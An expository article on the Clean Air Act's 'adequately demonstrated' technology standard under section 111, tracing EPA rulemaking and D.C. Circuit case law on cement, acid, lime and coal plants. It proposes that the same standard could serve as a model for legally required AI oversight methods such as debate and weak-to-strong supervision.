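# "Adequately Demonstrated" Technology Standards in US Environmental Law as a Model for AI Oversight Requirements

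## How the Clean Air Act turns a working control into a legal limit, and the proposal to copy it for AI

The Clean Air Act is the main federal law on air pollution in the United States. Section 111, which Congress added in 1970, directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit what new factories, power plants and other fixed installations may emit. EPA looks for a control method that works, estimates how much a plant using it would still emit, and makes that figure the legal limit for every new plant of the same kind. It does not base the limit on how much pollution people can safely breathe. The Act requires the method to have been "adequately demonstrated", but a method can meet this condition even if few plants use it at the time.

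A similar rule could in principle apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers are developing methods for checking what advanced AI systems do and correcting them, but the companies that train those systems may have little commercial reason to pay for the checks. Under a statute resembling section 111, a regulator could set a requirement based on research showing that a method works, even if no company had adopted it. How well the comparison holds depends on the details of how the air pollution rule works.

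### The definition in section 111(a)(1)

The phrase "adequately demonstrated" comes from the definition of a "standard of performance" in the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*. A standard of performance is an emission limit reflecting the reduction "achievable through the application of the best system of emission reduction" that the EPA Administrator "determines has been adequately demonstrated". The Administrator must consider cost, energy needs, and health and environmental effects unrelated to air quality.

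A "standard for emissions" limits what a plant releases, such as the parts per million of a gas in its exhaust, without requiring the plant to buy a particular machine.

The Act does not define "system". EPA's *Legal Memorandum Accompanying Clean Power Plan for Certain Issues* (2015) treats the lack of a definition as giving the agency discretion. The Clean Power Plan was a rule on carbon dioxide from power stations, and its "system" included shifting generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court rejected generation shifting as a basis for the rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) describes the agency's historical practice more narrowly, as a search for measures that improve the performance of individual plants.

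To choose the "best" system, EPA compares the demonstrated systems on cost and the other listed factors. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national Clean Air Act rules, has added the amount of pollution removed and the encouragement of new technology, and has left the weighting largely to the agency. The best system need not be the strictest. EPA wrote as early as 1979 that it might reject a more effective technology because of its cost.

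The definition requires a limit to be "achievable" and the system behind it to be one that "has been adequately demonstrated." EPA calls a limit achievable if it can reasonably project that the technology a plant needs to comply will be available when its owner builds the plant. An agency applying the definition therefore needs both evidence of how a control has performed in the past and a defensible prediction about plants that do not yet exist. A control can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. Courts have ruled out systems that are "purely theoretical or experimental" but have not insisted on routine use, which leaves a wide range between the two.

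Congress amended the definition in 1977 to require technological controls at new plants, then largely restored the 1970 wording in 1990.

### From a listed category to an enforceable limit

EPA begins by listing a source category, a group of plants that it regulates together, such as cement plants or coal-fired boilers. It lists a category if the category causes or contributes significantly to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA then has a year to propose limits for new plants in the category and, after taking written comments, another year to issue them. It may divide the category by class, type and size.

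The turbine rule of January 2026 shows the later steps. A stationary combustion turbine burns gas or liquid fuel to drive a generator or other machinery, and electric utilities alone run about 3,400 of them. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Two ways to reduce these emissions are what EPA calls combustion controls, which alter combustion so that less of the pollutant forms, and selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust chemically afterward. EPA chose combustion controls alone as the best system for most new turbines and added catalytic reduction for one subcategory. According to Columbia Law School's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*, that subcategory consists of large new turbines running above 45 percent of capacity over twelve months, although EPA had recommended catalytic reduction far more broadly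 under the Biden administration. So a control can be good enough to support a limit for one group of plants without being chosen as the best system for another.

EPA considers cost at this stage but says that it applies no fixed cut-off. It commonly divides the yearly cost of a control by the amount of pollution the control removes in a year, and compares the total cost with the industry's revenues and capital spending.

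After choosing the system, EPA determines the emission rate a plant can achieve with it under proper operation and maintenance. That rate becomes the standard, and EPA adds the testing, monitoring and reporting requirements it needs to tell whether plants comply. The limit can take more than one form. EPA's earlier turbine rules let an owner choose between a limit on the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust and a limit on their mass per unit of useful energy.

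The plant's owner may then meet the limit by any means, because Section 111(b)(5) generally forbids EPA to require a particular technological system. Adler and Stawasz (2024), in *Defining "Adequately Demonstrated"*, a policy brief from New York University School of Law, stress that an operator may use a cheaper approach than the one EPA studied if it delivers the same reduction. The demonstrated system thus determines how strict the limit is, and the industry remains free to find a better way to meet it. Where EPA cannot feasibly set or enforce a numerical limit, the Act lets it prescribe equipment or working practices instead.

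New limits take effect as soon as EPA issues them, and they also apply to plants whose construction began after the agency published its proposal. The turbine rule became final on 15 January 2026 but covers turbines whose construction began after 13 December 2024. A company therefore cannot avoid the limits by hurrying to build while EPA is still reading comments. Anyone who wants to overturn the rule must petition the D.C. Circuit within a short period and may generally raise only objections that somebody made to EPA during the comment period. Most disputes over whether a control is adequately demonstrated are therefore argued from the record, which contains the data, comments and reasons that EPA assembled.

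### New plants, existing plants and the eight-year review

Everything so far concerns section 111(b), which covers new plants and older ones whose owners alter them in ways that increase emissions. To explain the focus on construction, the Senate committee wrote in 1970 that the greatest feasible control at the time of building would be the most effective approach and, in the long run, the cheapest. EPA added in its 2015 memorandum that owners can spread the capital cost over a new plant's long working life.

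Under section 111(d), states set the binding limits for existing plants. EPA issues a guideline stating how much reduction the best system can achieve, and each state then writes standards for its own plants and submits a plan. A state may consider a plant's remaining useful life, among other factors. If a state submits no satisfactory plan, EPA can write one for it. The same definition applies to new and existing plants, but Adler and Stawasz point out that fitting a control to an old plant often costs more than designing it into a new one, so EPA may choose different best systems for the two.

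Section 111(d) applies only to pollutants that the Act's programmes on common and hazardous air pollutants do not cover. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas C. Jorling in Support of Respondents*, filed with the Supreme Court in *West Virginia*, Jorling argues that Congress deliberately wrote the section to fill this gap. He was minority counsel to the Senate committee when it drafted the 1970 amendments, so his account is first-hand, but he gave it half a century later and in support of EPA. Carbon dioxide from power stations became the main test of the provision, most recently in a 2024 rule based partly on carbon capture. The Administrator signed a partial repeal of that rule on 14 September 2026, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*.

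A limit based on the best technology of its day will become outdated. The original Act allowed EPA to revise its standards for new plants "from time to time", as Jorling notes, and Congress later required a review at least every eight years. EPA may skip a review that is inappropriate in light of readily available information on how well the standard is working. When it revises a standard, it must consider any emission reductions plants have achieved beyond what the standard requires. Despite the review requirement, EPA did not revise its 2006 turbine limits until 2026, after environmental groups sued in 2022 and obtained a court-approved settlement with deadlines.

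When better technology arrives between reviews, a state governor can apply to EPA with evidence that the new process "has been adequately demonstrated" and that the existing limit no longer reflects it. EPA then has three months to grant the application or reject it as insufficient.

The other provision lets a company building a plant ask EPA to waive the ordinary limit so that it can try a control nobody has yet demonstrated. EPA must find a substantial likelihood that the control will outperform the standard, or match it at lower cost, and the company must show that the control poses no unreasonable risk to health or safety. EPA may grant only as many waivers as it needs to find out whether the control works. Each waiver expires no later than seven years after it is granted or four years after the plant starts up, whichever comes first.

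### Other formulas in the same Act

The Clean Air Act contains several technology-based formulas, and the differences between them show how little existing use section 111 asks for.

Section 112 deals with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and mercury compounds. Before 1990 it gave EPA great discretion, and the agency set standards for only seven substances in two decades, according to Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*. Congress responded by listing more than a hundred pollutants itself and tying the standards to what the cleaner plants already do. Under the U.S. Code, the limit for a new plant must now be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar plant achieves in practice. For existing plants, the minimum is the average that the best-performing 12 percent achieve or, in a category of fewer than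 thirty, the best five. In a category of 200 plants, all with known emissions, EPA would average the best 24. EPA may set a stricter limit if it finds one achievable after considering cost, but it may not use cost to justify a limit weaker than the minimum.

A control that no similar plant has installed cannot raise a section 112 minimum, but it might still support a limit under section 111. Adler and Stawasz treat this contrast as evidence of what section 111 means, arguing that Congress knew how to tie a standard to what plants had already achieved and chose other words there. The inference is fair because, although the words "adequately demonstrated" date from 1970, before the 12 percent formula existed, Congress returned to the older wording of section 111's definition in the same 1990 law that introduced the formula. It supports the conclusion that a control need not be widespread, but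 it leaves open how much evidence short of widespread use is enough.

The authority issuing a permit for a large new facility decides what counts as "best available control technology" for that facility. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the programme concerned, it must require the greatest reduction it judges achievable there, given the energy, environmental and economic impacts. The resulting limit can be stricter than the national baseline set under section 111, but never weaker than a section 111 or section 112 standard. In areas that fail the national air quality standard for ozone, facilities must meet the stricter "lowest achievable" rate. EPA gives the example of a turbine in such an area, whose permit might require less than 5 parts per million of nitrogen oxides using catalytic reduction, but says that one such permit does not oblige it to set the same limit nationwide.

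### The proposal for AI

AI oversight means the procedures by which people, often with help from AI, check what an AI system does and correct it. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have relied heavily on people rating a model's answers and on training the model towards the answers they prefer. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A person can check a summary of a short article easily enough; finding a subtle flaw in a large body of computer code is another matter. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to keep working when the AI is more capable than the people or models checking it. Three of them recur in the research:

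- In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them.
- With AI-written critiques, a model points out faults in a piece of work so that a human evaluator knows where to look.
- In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable model provides the training signal for a more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems that surpass them.

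The argument for a legal requirement modelled on section 111 then runs as follows.

1. Developers compete with one another, and any of them may decline to pay for costly oversight if its rivals do not pay too.
2. Research can still show that an oversight method works at a cost developers could bear.
3. A legal duty can rest on that showing, without waiting for developers to adopt the method.
4. The duty binds all rivals alike, so a developer that complies does not fall behind the others for doing so.
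5. Research that no developer would adopt voluntarily can therefore still change what developers do.

Nobody appears to have published this argument as a whole, but parts of it are familiar in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. One plan in that field is to find training methods that companies could use today, demonstrate their value, and get them adopted through persuasion or through companies' wish to look responsible to staff, funders and critics. A well-supported result then serves as an indicator of best practice. A rule modelled on Section 111 would add legal compulsion, so the comparison with environmental law has to show how a recognised best practice could become a binding rule.

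Air pollution law supports parts of the argument. Adler and Stawasz make the same claim about incentives when they write that EPA's standards are useful because industry would not otherwise take the steps they require. The claim is less certain for AI oversight, because a method that catches a model's mistakes may also improve the product, so a developer might pay for it without any law. Section 111(b) is a close model for treating rivals equally, since one national limit applies to every new plant in a category or subcategory. Section 111(d) is a looser model, because states can make allowances for individual plants. Neither section's rules reach competitors outside the country.

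A research result leads to a legal duty less directly than the numbered version implies. EPA must judge a demonstrated control to be the best before basing a limit on it, and the turbine rule shows how far that judgement can narrow a control's reach. The limit also ordinarily requires a result rather than a particular method. A statute that copied this feature would let a developer ignore debate or AI-written critiques if it could reach the required level of oversight in some other way. The research would still have changed practice by setting that level, even if nobody used the tested method.

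## What "adequately demonstrated" means

Congress did not define "adequately demonstrated", and the D.C. Circuit supplied most of its meaning in two 1973 decisions. Its two outer limits come from 1970 congressional committee reports, written before the Clean Air Act amendments became law.

The House and Senate committees each explained what they meant by "available" technology. Senate Report 91-1196 says such technology need not "be in actual routine use somewhere", and House Report 91-1146 says it cannot be "purely theoretical or experimental". Negotiators from the two chambers later agreed on the phrase now in the Act, "adequately demonstrated", as a compromise. Their report does not discuss the phrase, as the D.C. Circuit points out in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The committee reports are good evidence of what members of Congress had in mind, but it was the court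 that applied both limits to the enacted words, reasoning that EPA must adequately demonstrate that there will be available technology.

### The cement plants

To make Portland cement, the ordinary cement in concrete, plants heat powdered limestone and clay in a kiln to about 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. The exhaust carries dust, which plants in the early 1970s caught with either electrostatic precipitators, which charge the particles and pull them out of the gas, or baghouses, which filter the gas through fabric. In December 1971 EPA limited new plants to 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed to the kiln, averaged over two hours.

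The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that a limit was adequately demonstrated only if some existing cement plant could meet it. Section 111(b) governs plants that nobody has built yet, so the court looked to "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future". EPA may project from existing technology if the projection is reasonable and does not rest on "crystal ball" inquiry. The court also tied the projection to lead time, the period before plants must comply. The cement limits applied to new plants immediately, so EPA had less room to assume improvements than it would have had with a deadline a year or two away.

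EPA won on the meaning of the phrase but lost on its evidence. It had relied mainly on an April 1971 test at the Dragon Cement plant in Pennsylvania, where a kiln with a baghouse emitted only 0.20 pounds per ton. During the comment period, the manufacturers had access only to a summary of the results. They received the full details in April 1972, four months after EPA adopted the rule.

One of the companies gave the data to Ralph Striker, an engineer who designed cement plants. About 35 percent of the raw feed turns into carbon dioxide in the kiln, so Striker could calculate the feed rate from the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. Using EPA's figures, he got 22 tons an hour, but the test report listed 44. He concluded that the testers had greatly underestimated the volume of exhaust gas and that the plant had emitted about 0.40 pounds per ton, well over the limit.

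The court had already returned the record to EPA once, in October 1972, so that the agency could respond. EPA put Striker's analysis in the file and wrote nothing about it. The judges said they were not competent to decide whether he was right, but they would not uphold the limit until EPA had answered him, so they remanded the record, sending it back to the agency for more work. EPA has to answer a comment only if the critic shows why the alleged mistake could have changed the result, as Striker had done.

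The court found other gaps between the tests and the rule:

- The testers at Dragon had sampled for at most 30 minutes at a time, although the limit was a two-hour average.
- A handwritten note recorded that an undersized baghouse was holding back production there, although a plant proving its compliance had to run at its maximum rate.
- Dragon mixed its ingredients dry, but the rule also covered plants that mix them with water. The author of a government study that EPA had cited suggested about three passing tests for each variation of the process.

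EPA had also tested a wet-process plant in Oregon. With the sampling method the agency finally adopted, the three runs gave 0.247, 0.309 and 0.261 pounds per ton, so two met the limit and one just missed it. But the testers sampled only during normal operation and paused for interruptions, some caused by leaking filter bags and broken dust-removal equipment. In court, EPA's lawyers tried to play down the tests, but the judges refused to let them substitute new reasons for those the agency had given when it issued the rule.

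The court also considered whether anyone could measure compliance with a second limit, under which smoke could block no more than 10 percent of light. EPA relied on trained observers to judge this by eye. The manufacturers cited an experiment in which six trained inspectors looked at a plume known to block no light. All six rated it above zero, and three rated it above 20 percent. The court required EPA to show that observers could judge 10 percent with reasonable accuracy.

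EPA still did not need a plant that already met the limits. The court said that the agency could properly have relied on reasoned extrapolation from existing data, together with testimony from experts and equipment vendors, though it warned that vendors have an interest in the outcome. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1974, as the D.C. Circuit (1975) noted when the case returned. By then EPA had given its explanation, and the court upheld the cement standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975). Correcting the defect had taken almost two years.

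### The acid plants

Ten weeks after the cement decision, another panel of the same court decided the challenge to EPA's limits for sulfuric acid plants and coal-fired boilers. Most acid plants burn sulfur to make sulfur dioxide, convert it to sulfur trioxide over a catalyst, and absorb the trioxide in acid. Some sulfur dioxide is not converted and goes up the stack. A dual absorption plant puts the leftover gas through a second round of conversion and absorption, so less escapes. Companies in Europe used the system extensively, but when EPA ran its tests, only one American plant did, American Cyanamid's Warners plant. EPA set the limit at 4.0 pounds of sulfur dioxide per ton of acid.

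The manufacturers accepted dual absorption as the best demonstrated system for plants that burn pure sulfur, but they objected to the emission limit and suggested 6.5 pounds, roughly what the Warners plant's designers had expected it to emit. In *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit therefore separated two requirements that the cement decision had tended to treat as one: the system must be adequately demonstrated, and the standard must be achievable.

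In Essex Chemical Corp. v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the D.C. Circuit defined an adequately demonstrated system as one "shown to be reasonably reliable, reasonably efficient", which EPA can reasonably expect to control pollution "without becoming exorbitantly costly in an economic or environmental way". A standard is achievable if it lies within what such a system can do. Plants need not routinely meet the standard before EPA adopts it, but the standard cannot be purely theoretical or experimental.

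EPA's tests at Warners had measured less than 2.0 pounds per ton, against a limit of 4.0. The court gave them almost no weight because the plant had been running at about 52 percent of capacity. It also discounted the low figures from Europe, since nobody had recorded what share of capacity those plants were running at. The remaining evidence was the company's own measurements near full capacity. Three readings met the limit, at 2.7, 3.5 and 4.0 pounds, but the average of nineteen was about 4.6, some 15 percent above the limit. The court still upheld the limit, citing Congress's intention that new plants be controlled to the "maximum practicable degree".

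EPA won with these mediocre figures after failing to win with better ones for cement, where the Dragon test had come in a third below its limit. The outcomes differed because of how the agency handled the evidence. The acid manufacturers had seen the data in time to comment, and their trade association agreed that the measurements were accurate. The cement manufacturers had seen their data late, and EPA had left a serious challenge to it unanswered.

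About a fifth of the industry consisted of "recycle" plants, which make acid from refinery wastes and similar materials instead of pure sulfur. These materials give a weaker gas that is harder to convert. EPA had suggested that dual absorption would also work for many of these plants, but the court found no support for this in the record and wrote that for such plants the system "simply has not been 'adequately demonstrated'". A technology can therefore be adequately demonstrated for only some of the plants in an industry.

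For recycle plants, EPA had to base the limit on a different control, a scrubber that washes sulfur dioxide out of the exhaust with a chemical solution. The only recycle plant in the country with a scrubber had emitted 2.59 and 2.85 pounds per ton near full capacity, and the court accepted this as proof that the limit was achievable. But the scrubber also produced up to 52 pounds of liquid waste per ton of acid, nearly twenty tons a day at a large plant, and EPA had said little more than that operators would have to consider disposal. The court remanded this part of the rule because a system that did more harm to water than it prevented in the air could hardly be the "best" one.

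The *Essex* court also remanded the limits for both acid plants and boilers because they applied even during start-up, shutdown and malfunction. EPA had conceded in August 1972 that even a properly run plant would sometimes exceed the limits at those times, and said it usually handled such cases through enforcement discretion. The judges in *Portland Cement* had already objected that companies must know in advance what counts as a violation. In *Essex* the court held that the record did not support a "never to be exceeded" standard, and it told EPA to consider a rule the agency had since proposed, which would normally excuse unavoidable breaches if the operator reported them.

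### The dispute over "has been"

Opponents of EPA's carbon capture rules have revived the argument that the phrase requires more than this. In *Comments on the Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2025), the Attorneys General of West Virginia, Indiana, Kentucky and other states point out that the Act refers to a system that "has been" demonstrated, and that the Supreme Court has elsewhere read the present perfect as referring to a completed act. A 1970 dictionary defines "demonstrate" as to show clearly, with evidence and examples. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia v. EPA*, described the required system as one with "a proven track record". Section 111 also has a separate waiver for companies that want to try an unproven control, which it calls an "innovative technological system". The states argue that Congress would have had little reason to provide for innovation separately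 if the ordinary standard already allowed EPA to require it.

On this reading, a few troubled installations demonstrate little. The attorneys general point to Boundary Dam, a Canadian coal plant that captured 89.7 percent of its carbon dioxide over three days. They say its longer-term rate never exceeded 63 percent between 2015 and 2022. The plant also treated only three-quarters of its exhaust, a steadier stream than the full flow. Public subsidy is another reason for doubt, because a subsidized plant may show that the equipment works without showing that an ordinary owner could afford it.

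They also argue that if the agency's projection proves wrong after the short period for challenging a rule has passed, the states may be left enforcing a limit that plants cannot meet, with no way to contest it. The eight-year review is a weak safeguard against this because EPA may delay it, as it did with the turbine limits.

The dispute is over whether, and how far ahead, EPA may project which technologies might become adequately demonstrated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says EPA has no authority to do this. In its 2025 repeal proposal, EPA accepted some projection, but no further ahead than the eight-year review, and the attorneys general thought even that allowed too much. On the other side, the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia argued that the proposal's reading was inconsistent with the case law. EPA has since found that 90 percent carbon capture is not adequately demonstrated,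 according to the National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026).

The statutory definition is partly backward-looking and partly forward-looking. "Has been" applies to the system and "achievable" to the limit, which is how the court divided them in *Essex*. The verb tense means that the demonstration must happen before EPA issues the rule, but it doesn't establish how many plants the demonstration needs, because one plant can complete an act as well as a hundred can. That number depends on the word "adequately", and the Act leaves it to the Administrator to determine whether a system has been adequately demonstrated. The Act's separate treatment of innovative systems shows that it distinguishes demonstrated controls from undemonstrated ones, but doesn't show where the line falls.

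The legislative history helps EPA somewhat less than its defenders suggest. Adler and Stawasz rely on the Senate committee's remark about routine use and its wish that the standards encourage "constant improvement" in pollution control. They acknowledge that the committee was discussing the word "available", but argue that its reasoning applies even more strongly to the words Congress finally chose. One could as easily argue the opposite, since "demonstrated" sounds more demanding than "available". The contrast with section 112, which ties its minimum limits to what plants already achieve, supports EPA better.

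Since 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Adler and Stawasz argue that this does not unsettle the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of "adequately demonstrated," because that interpretation was the court's own and predates the doctrine of deference that the Supreme Court has now abandoned. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) argues in a court brief, on which Adler was counsel, that the court's role is still to set the outer boundaries of EPA's discretion and then check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Both arguments are sound for the D.C. Circuit, but its precedents do not bind the Supreme Court.

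### Three cases between the boundaries

A control that has worked only in a laboratory prototype fails on either reading, because nobody has shown that it is reliable in a working plant. Prototype tests can still support a limit when combined with other evidence. In *Essex*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a sulfur dioxide limit for boilers burning high-sulfur coal, even though the full-size scrubber that EPA had tested narrowly missed it. Prototype tests helped support the limit, as did manufacturers' guarantees for plants under construction, which promised to remove more than 80 percent of the sulfur dioxide when 70 to 75 percent would generally be enough. On the narrower reading, those guarantees would count for little because they are promises about plants that have yet to run.

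A single full-size plant was enough to support the acid limit. The Institute for Policy Integrity cites *Essex* for this point, noting that one American plant had met the target on only three occasions. It describes the readings correctly but leaves out that the industry had conceded the system worked and that European companies already used it widely, so the decision is weaker authority for a control that only one plant in the world has ever operated. The narrower reading gives a divided answer on the same facts, because dual absorption had a track record in 1971 but the 4.0-pound limit did not.

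The two readings are closest when a control is common in another industry. Such a control is already in commercial use, and the attorneys general say that EPA always pointed to some technology in commercial use in its early rules for existing plants. The remaining question is whether the control will work in the new setting. Baghouses were common at cement plants in 1971, but no full-size one had run on a coal-fired boiler, and EPA set a looser dust limit for boilers. When the cement manufacturers called this unfair, the court in *Portland Cement* replied that the Act does not require uniform limits across industries, but accepted that evidence from one industry may bear on what is technically possible in another. The recycle plants show how such an inference fails when nobody has examined the differences between the settings. Adler and Stawasz note that in 1999 the same court accepted an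 inference from one type of source to another.

The narrower reading is therefore strongest as an argument against a limit that depends on the control itself improving after EPA issues the rule, and much weaker against a limit that only a few plants can meet today.

### The conditions the two decisions impose

The courts soon treated the two 1973 decisions as a single test, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1976) shows in its summary of a later case on dust emissions. Together they require the following of EPA:

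1. The agency must show that the system is reasonably reliable and efficient in the kind of plant it will regulate, without exorbitant economic or environmental cost.
2. The limit must be within the system's reach, though plants need not already meet it routinely.
3. Any projection must start from existing technology, state its assumptions and fit the lead time. The agency should also estimate how far wrong it might be.
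4. The tests behind the limit should match the conditions under which plants must later prove compliance, including the rate of production and the method of measurement, or EPA must explain the difference.
5. The rule must allow for start-up, shutdown and malfunction if even a well-run plant will exceed the limit at those times.
6. EPA must disclose its data in time for others to criticise them, and it must answer any criticism that could change the result.

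## How results from a few plants are extended to an industry

A section 111 limit covers plants that nobody has built yet, so EPA has to infer what they can achieve from results elsewhere. It can reason from a few plants to the rest of their industry, from one kind of plant to another, or from a control's current performance to its future performance. Evidence that supports one of these inferences may do little to support the others.

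### From tested plants to the whole category

The D.C. Circuit's *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1980) is the main authority on extending results across an industry. Manufacturers make lime by heating crushed limestone, usually in a rotating cylindrical furnace called a rotary kiln. Without controls, such a kiln gives off 150 to 200 pounds of dust for each ton of lime. In March 1978, EPA limited new and modified kilns to 0.3 pounds of dust per ton of limestone fed in, less than a third of what the average state rule allowed.

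EPA relied on baghouses, electrostatic precipitators and scrubbers, and a survey of 85 American rotary kilns had found all three in use. The manufacturers mainly objected that EPA's tests did not show that plants throughout the industry could keep to the limit with this equipment.

EPA had picked out 39 plants that appeared to be well controlled, visited them, and measured emissions at six.

| Plant | Control | Fuel | Output during test, as % of rated capacity | Met the limit? |
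|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Baghouse | Coal, 1.3% sulfur | 92 | No |
| B | Baghouse | Coal, 0.6% sulfur | 111 | Yes |
| C | Precipitator | Oil or gas | 97 | Yes |
| D | Precipitator | Oil or gas | 86 to slightly over 100 | Consistently only below capacity |
| E | Baghouse | Coal, 0.92% sulfur | 91 | Yes |
| F | Scrubber | Coal, 1.86% sulfur | 95 | No |

Only three of the six met the limit consistently, but the court's main reason for sending the rule back was that EPA had not shown that the tested plants resembled the rest of the industry. EPA's own support document said that a standard must hold "for all variations of operating conditions being considered anywhere in the country". The record pointed to five conditions that might affect emissions, and EPA had not adequately explained how its tests allowed for them:

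- Size and chemistry of the stone. Kilns take stone from a quarter of an inch to two and a half inches across, and larger stone generally makes less dust. EPA gave no stone sizes for the tested plants and little information about the stone's composition.
- Speed of the gas in the kiln, which depends partly on how hard the operator runs it. EPA's contractor reported that at one plant, raising production from 100 to 135 percent of capacity doubled emissions, while cutting it to 75 percent lowered them by only 8 percent.
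- Amount of dust. Three of the tested kilns produced dust equal to 22 to 25 percent of the weight of the lime. The industry's figures for eleven plants ranged from 6 to 35 percent. EPA had claimed that heavy dust made control more difficult, and also that the dust leaving a baghouse hardly changed with the amount going in.
- Fuel. Both kilns with precipitators burned oil or gas, although EPA expected new kilns to burn coal. Coal changes the chemistry of the dust and so affects how well a precipitator can charge and collect it. EPA believed that a properly designed precipitator would cope easily but did not give the basis for this belief.
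- Size of the dust particles. Baghouses and precipitators catch coarse dust better than fine dust, and a study EPA had relied on cautioned that particle sizes might differ from state to state with the limestone. As far as the court could tell, EPA had collected no data on them.

The results for coal show why these gaps mattered. Of the four coal-burning kilns, the two that passed used coal with less than 1 percent sulfur, and the two that failed used coal with more. EPA expected the coal at new plants to average about 3 percent sulfur. This pattern was unfavourable to EPA's conclusion, and the agency had not discussed it. However, four kilns are too few to establish that sulfur caused the failures, and EPA blamed Plant F's result on the low pressure of its scrubber.

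EPA had also excluded the results from Plant A, saying that outside air was leaking into its baghouse and that the plant therefore did not represent the best technology. The evidence for the leak was apparently a high oxygen reading, which a critic called "thermodynamically impossible" and EPA conceded was wrong. That left the poor result itself as the only reason for excluding the plant. Any limit will look achievable if the agency drops the plants that miss it, and the D.C. Circuit did not accept the exclusion. EPA expected about 80 percent of the new and modified plants to use baghouses, but it had tested only three baghouse plants, including Plant A. The court reasoned that if a third of the plants EPA chose for their good controls fail, the limit may be unachievable or the plants may have been poor choices, and EPA has to show which.

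EPA set a separate limit for hydrators, the machines that add water to lime. It tested two hydrators three times each, and average emissions at both were below the limit. The court sent this limit back too, because both plants processed lime from the same broad type of stone and EPA had not said whether that made the dust easier to catch.

EPA also limited how much light the kilns' smoke could block, using evidence from the same tests. Coarse dust is easier to collect and blocks less light, so a kiln whose limestone produced coarse dust could meet both limits with ordinary controls. Meeting the light limit would then add little to the evidence from meeting the dust limit.

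#### Who has to fill the gaps

At a meeting in April 1976, an industry representative told EPA that crystal structure differs between limestones and that emissions could therefore vary greatly from plant to plant. The EPA officials had not known this. They offered to reconsider the limit if the industry sent data, and to test more plants if it suggested suitable ones. The industry sent no data and suggested no plants. The judges found this troubling and wondered whether the data would have hurt the industry's case.

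They nevertheless put the initial burden on EPA, because the Act makes the agency responsible for setting achievable limits and EPA's own documents treated particle size as relevant. EPA must identify the conditions that could substantially change emissions or the performance of the control, and determine which of them matter. If it relies on tests, it must also choose or use them so that they give some assurance that the industry as a whole can meet the limit across the range of those conditions.

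A uniform limit must therefore be achievable under the "most adverse conditions which can reasonably be expected to recur". The court made an exception for conditions that EPA has counted as a cost. If kilns can meet a limit only with large stone, for example, EPA cannot simply assume that plants will have it, but may be able to defend the limit by counting what it would cost them to use it.

Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, EPA may rely on a well-founded assumption if it states the assumption and, where a test could have checked it, explains why it did not run one. It may weigh the expense and delay of more testing against the benefit of issuing a rule sooner. It does not have to test every plant or reach 95 percent certainty. One plant can be enough if it is the only one available, or if EPA shows that it is representative, and the court cited *Essex* as an example. EPA had little excuse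 for thin evidence on lime because there were many plants, the controls were widespread, and engineers had known for years how to measure dust in exhaust.

The judges suggested that EPA might already have the data it needed and that answering their concerns could be "a fairly simple matter". According to EPA's history of the rule, the agency made a new proposal in September 1982 and issued the final rule in April 1984, six years after the original limit.

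#### The coal plants

The court upheld a more ambitious rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Judge Wald wrote both opinions, though the outcomes differed.

EPA's June 1979 rule limited sulfur dioxide and dust from new coal-fired power stations. Under the previous limits, from 1971, a company could meet the sulfur dioxide limit just by buying low-sulfur coal. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two Navajo chapters asked EPA to require a 90 percent reduction, arguing that the technology had advanced. The 1979 rule required this, with an exception for plants whose emissions were already low. The Sierra Club thought the exception was too generous, while utilities objected that 90 percent was too strict.

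EPA set a limit that varied with the sulfur content of the coal. A plant had to remove 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide that its coal would otherwise release, or at least 70 percent if it emitted less than 0.60 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. Coal that would release 6 pounds without controls therefore needed a 90 percent reduction to reach 0.60, coal that would release 3 pounds needed about 80 percent, and the coals lowest in sulfur needed 70 percent. No plant could emit more than 1.2 pounds per million Btu, whatever percentage it removed.

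The D.C. Circuit held that section 111 permits such a sliding scale. The Act lets EPA divide a category, and the congressional negotiators who added the percentage requirement in 1977 had said that EPA could set a range to reflect "varying fuel characteristics". Lime manufacturers had suggested subcategories for a similar reason, and EPA had offered to consider them if it received evidence. A regulator that knows its tests do not represent everyone can thus set different limits for different groups instead of proving that one limit suits them all.

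Fluctuation over time was a separate problem. A scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide on average will sometimes remove less, so that average does not prove that a plant can comply with a 90 percent limit. EPA relied on a long-term removal rate of 92 percent and an assumption about how much scrubber performance varies. It also counted the sulfur that operators could remove by washing the coal before burning it. The court reviewed each of these points and declined to set the limit aside.

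EPA had supported the 1979 limit with claims about both the average and the variation around it. Its evidence on variation was weaker for lime kilns. Plant D could meet the kiln limit on some runs but not others, and EPA had not explained what that meant for a kiln running at full capacity. Under the 1979 rule, the scrubber also did not have to achieve the whole reduction, because coal washing could provide part of it.

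### From one kind of source to another

EPA sometimes has no results from the kind of plant it wants to regulate. This was the case in *Lignite Energy Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1999), a challenge to limits on nitrogen oxides from new boilers. EPA based the limits on selective catalytic reduction together with combustion controls, the two methods it later considered for turbines. The limits were equivalent to 0.15 pounds per million Btu for electric utility boilers and 0.20 pounds for industrial boilers.

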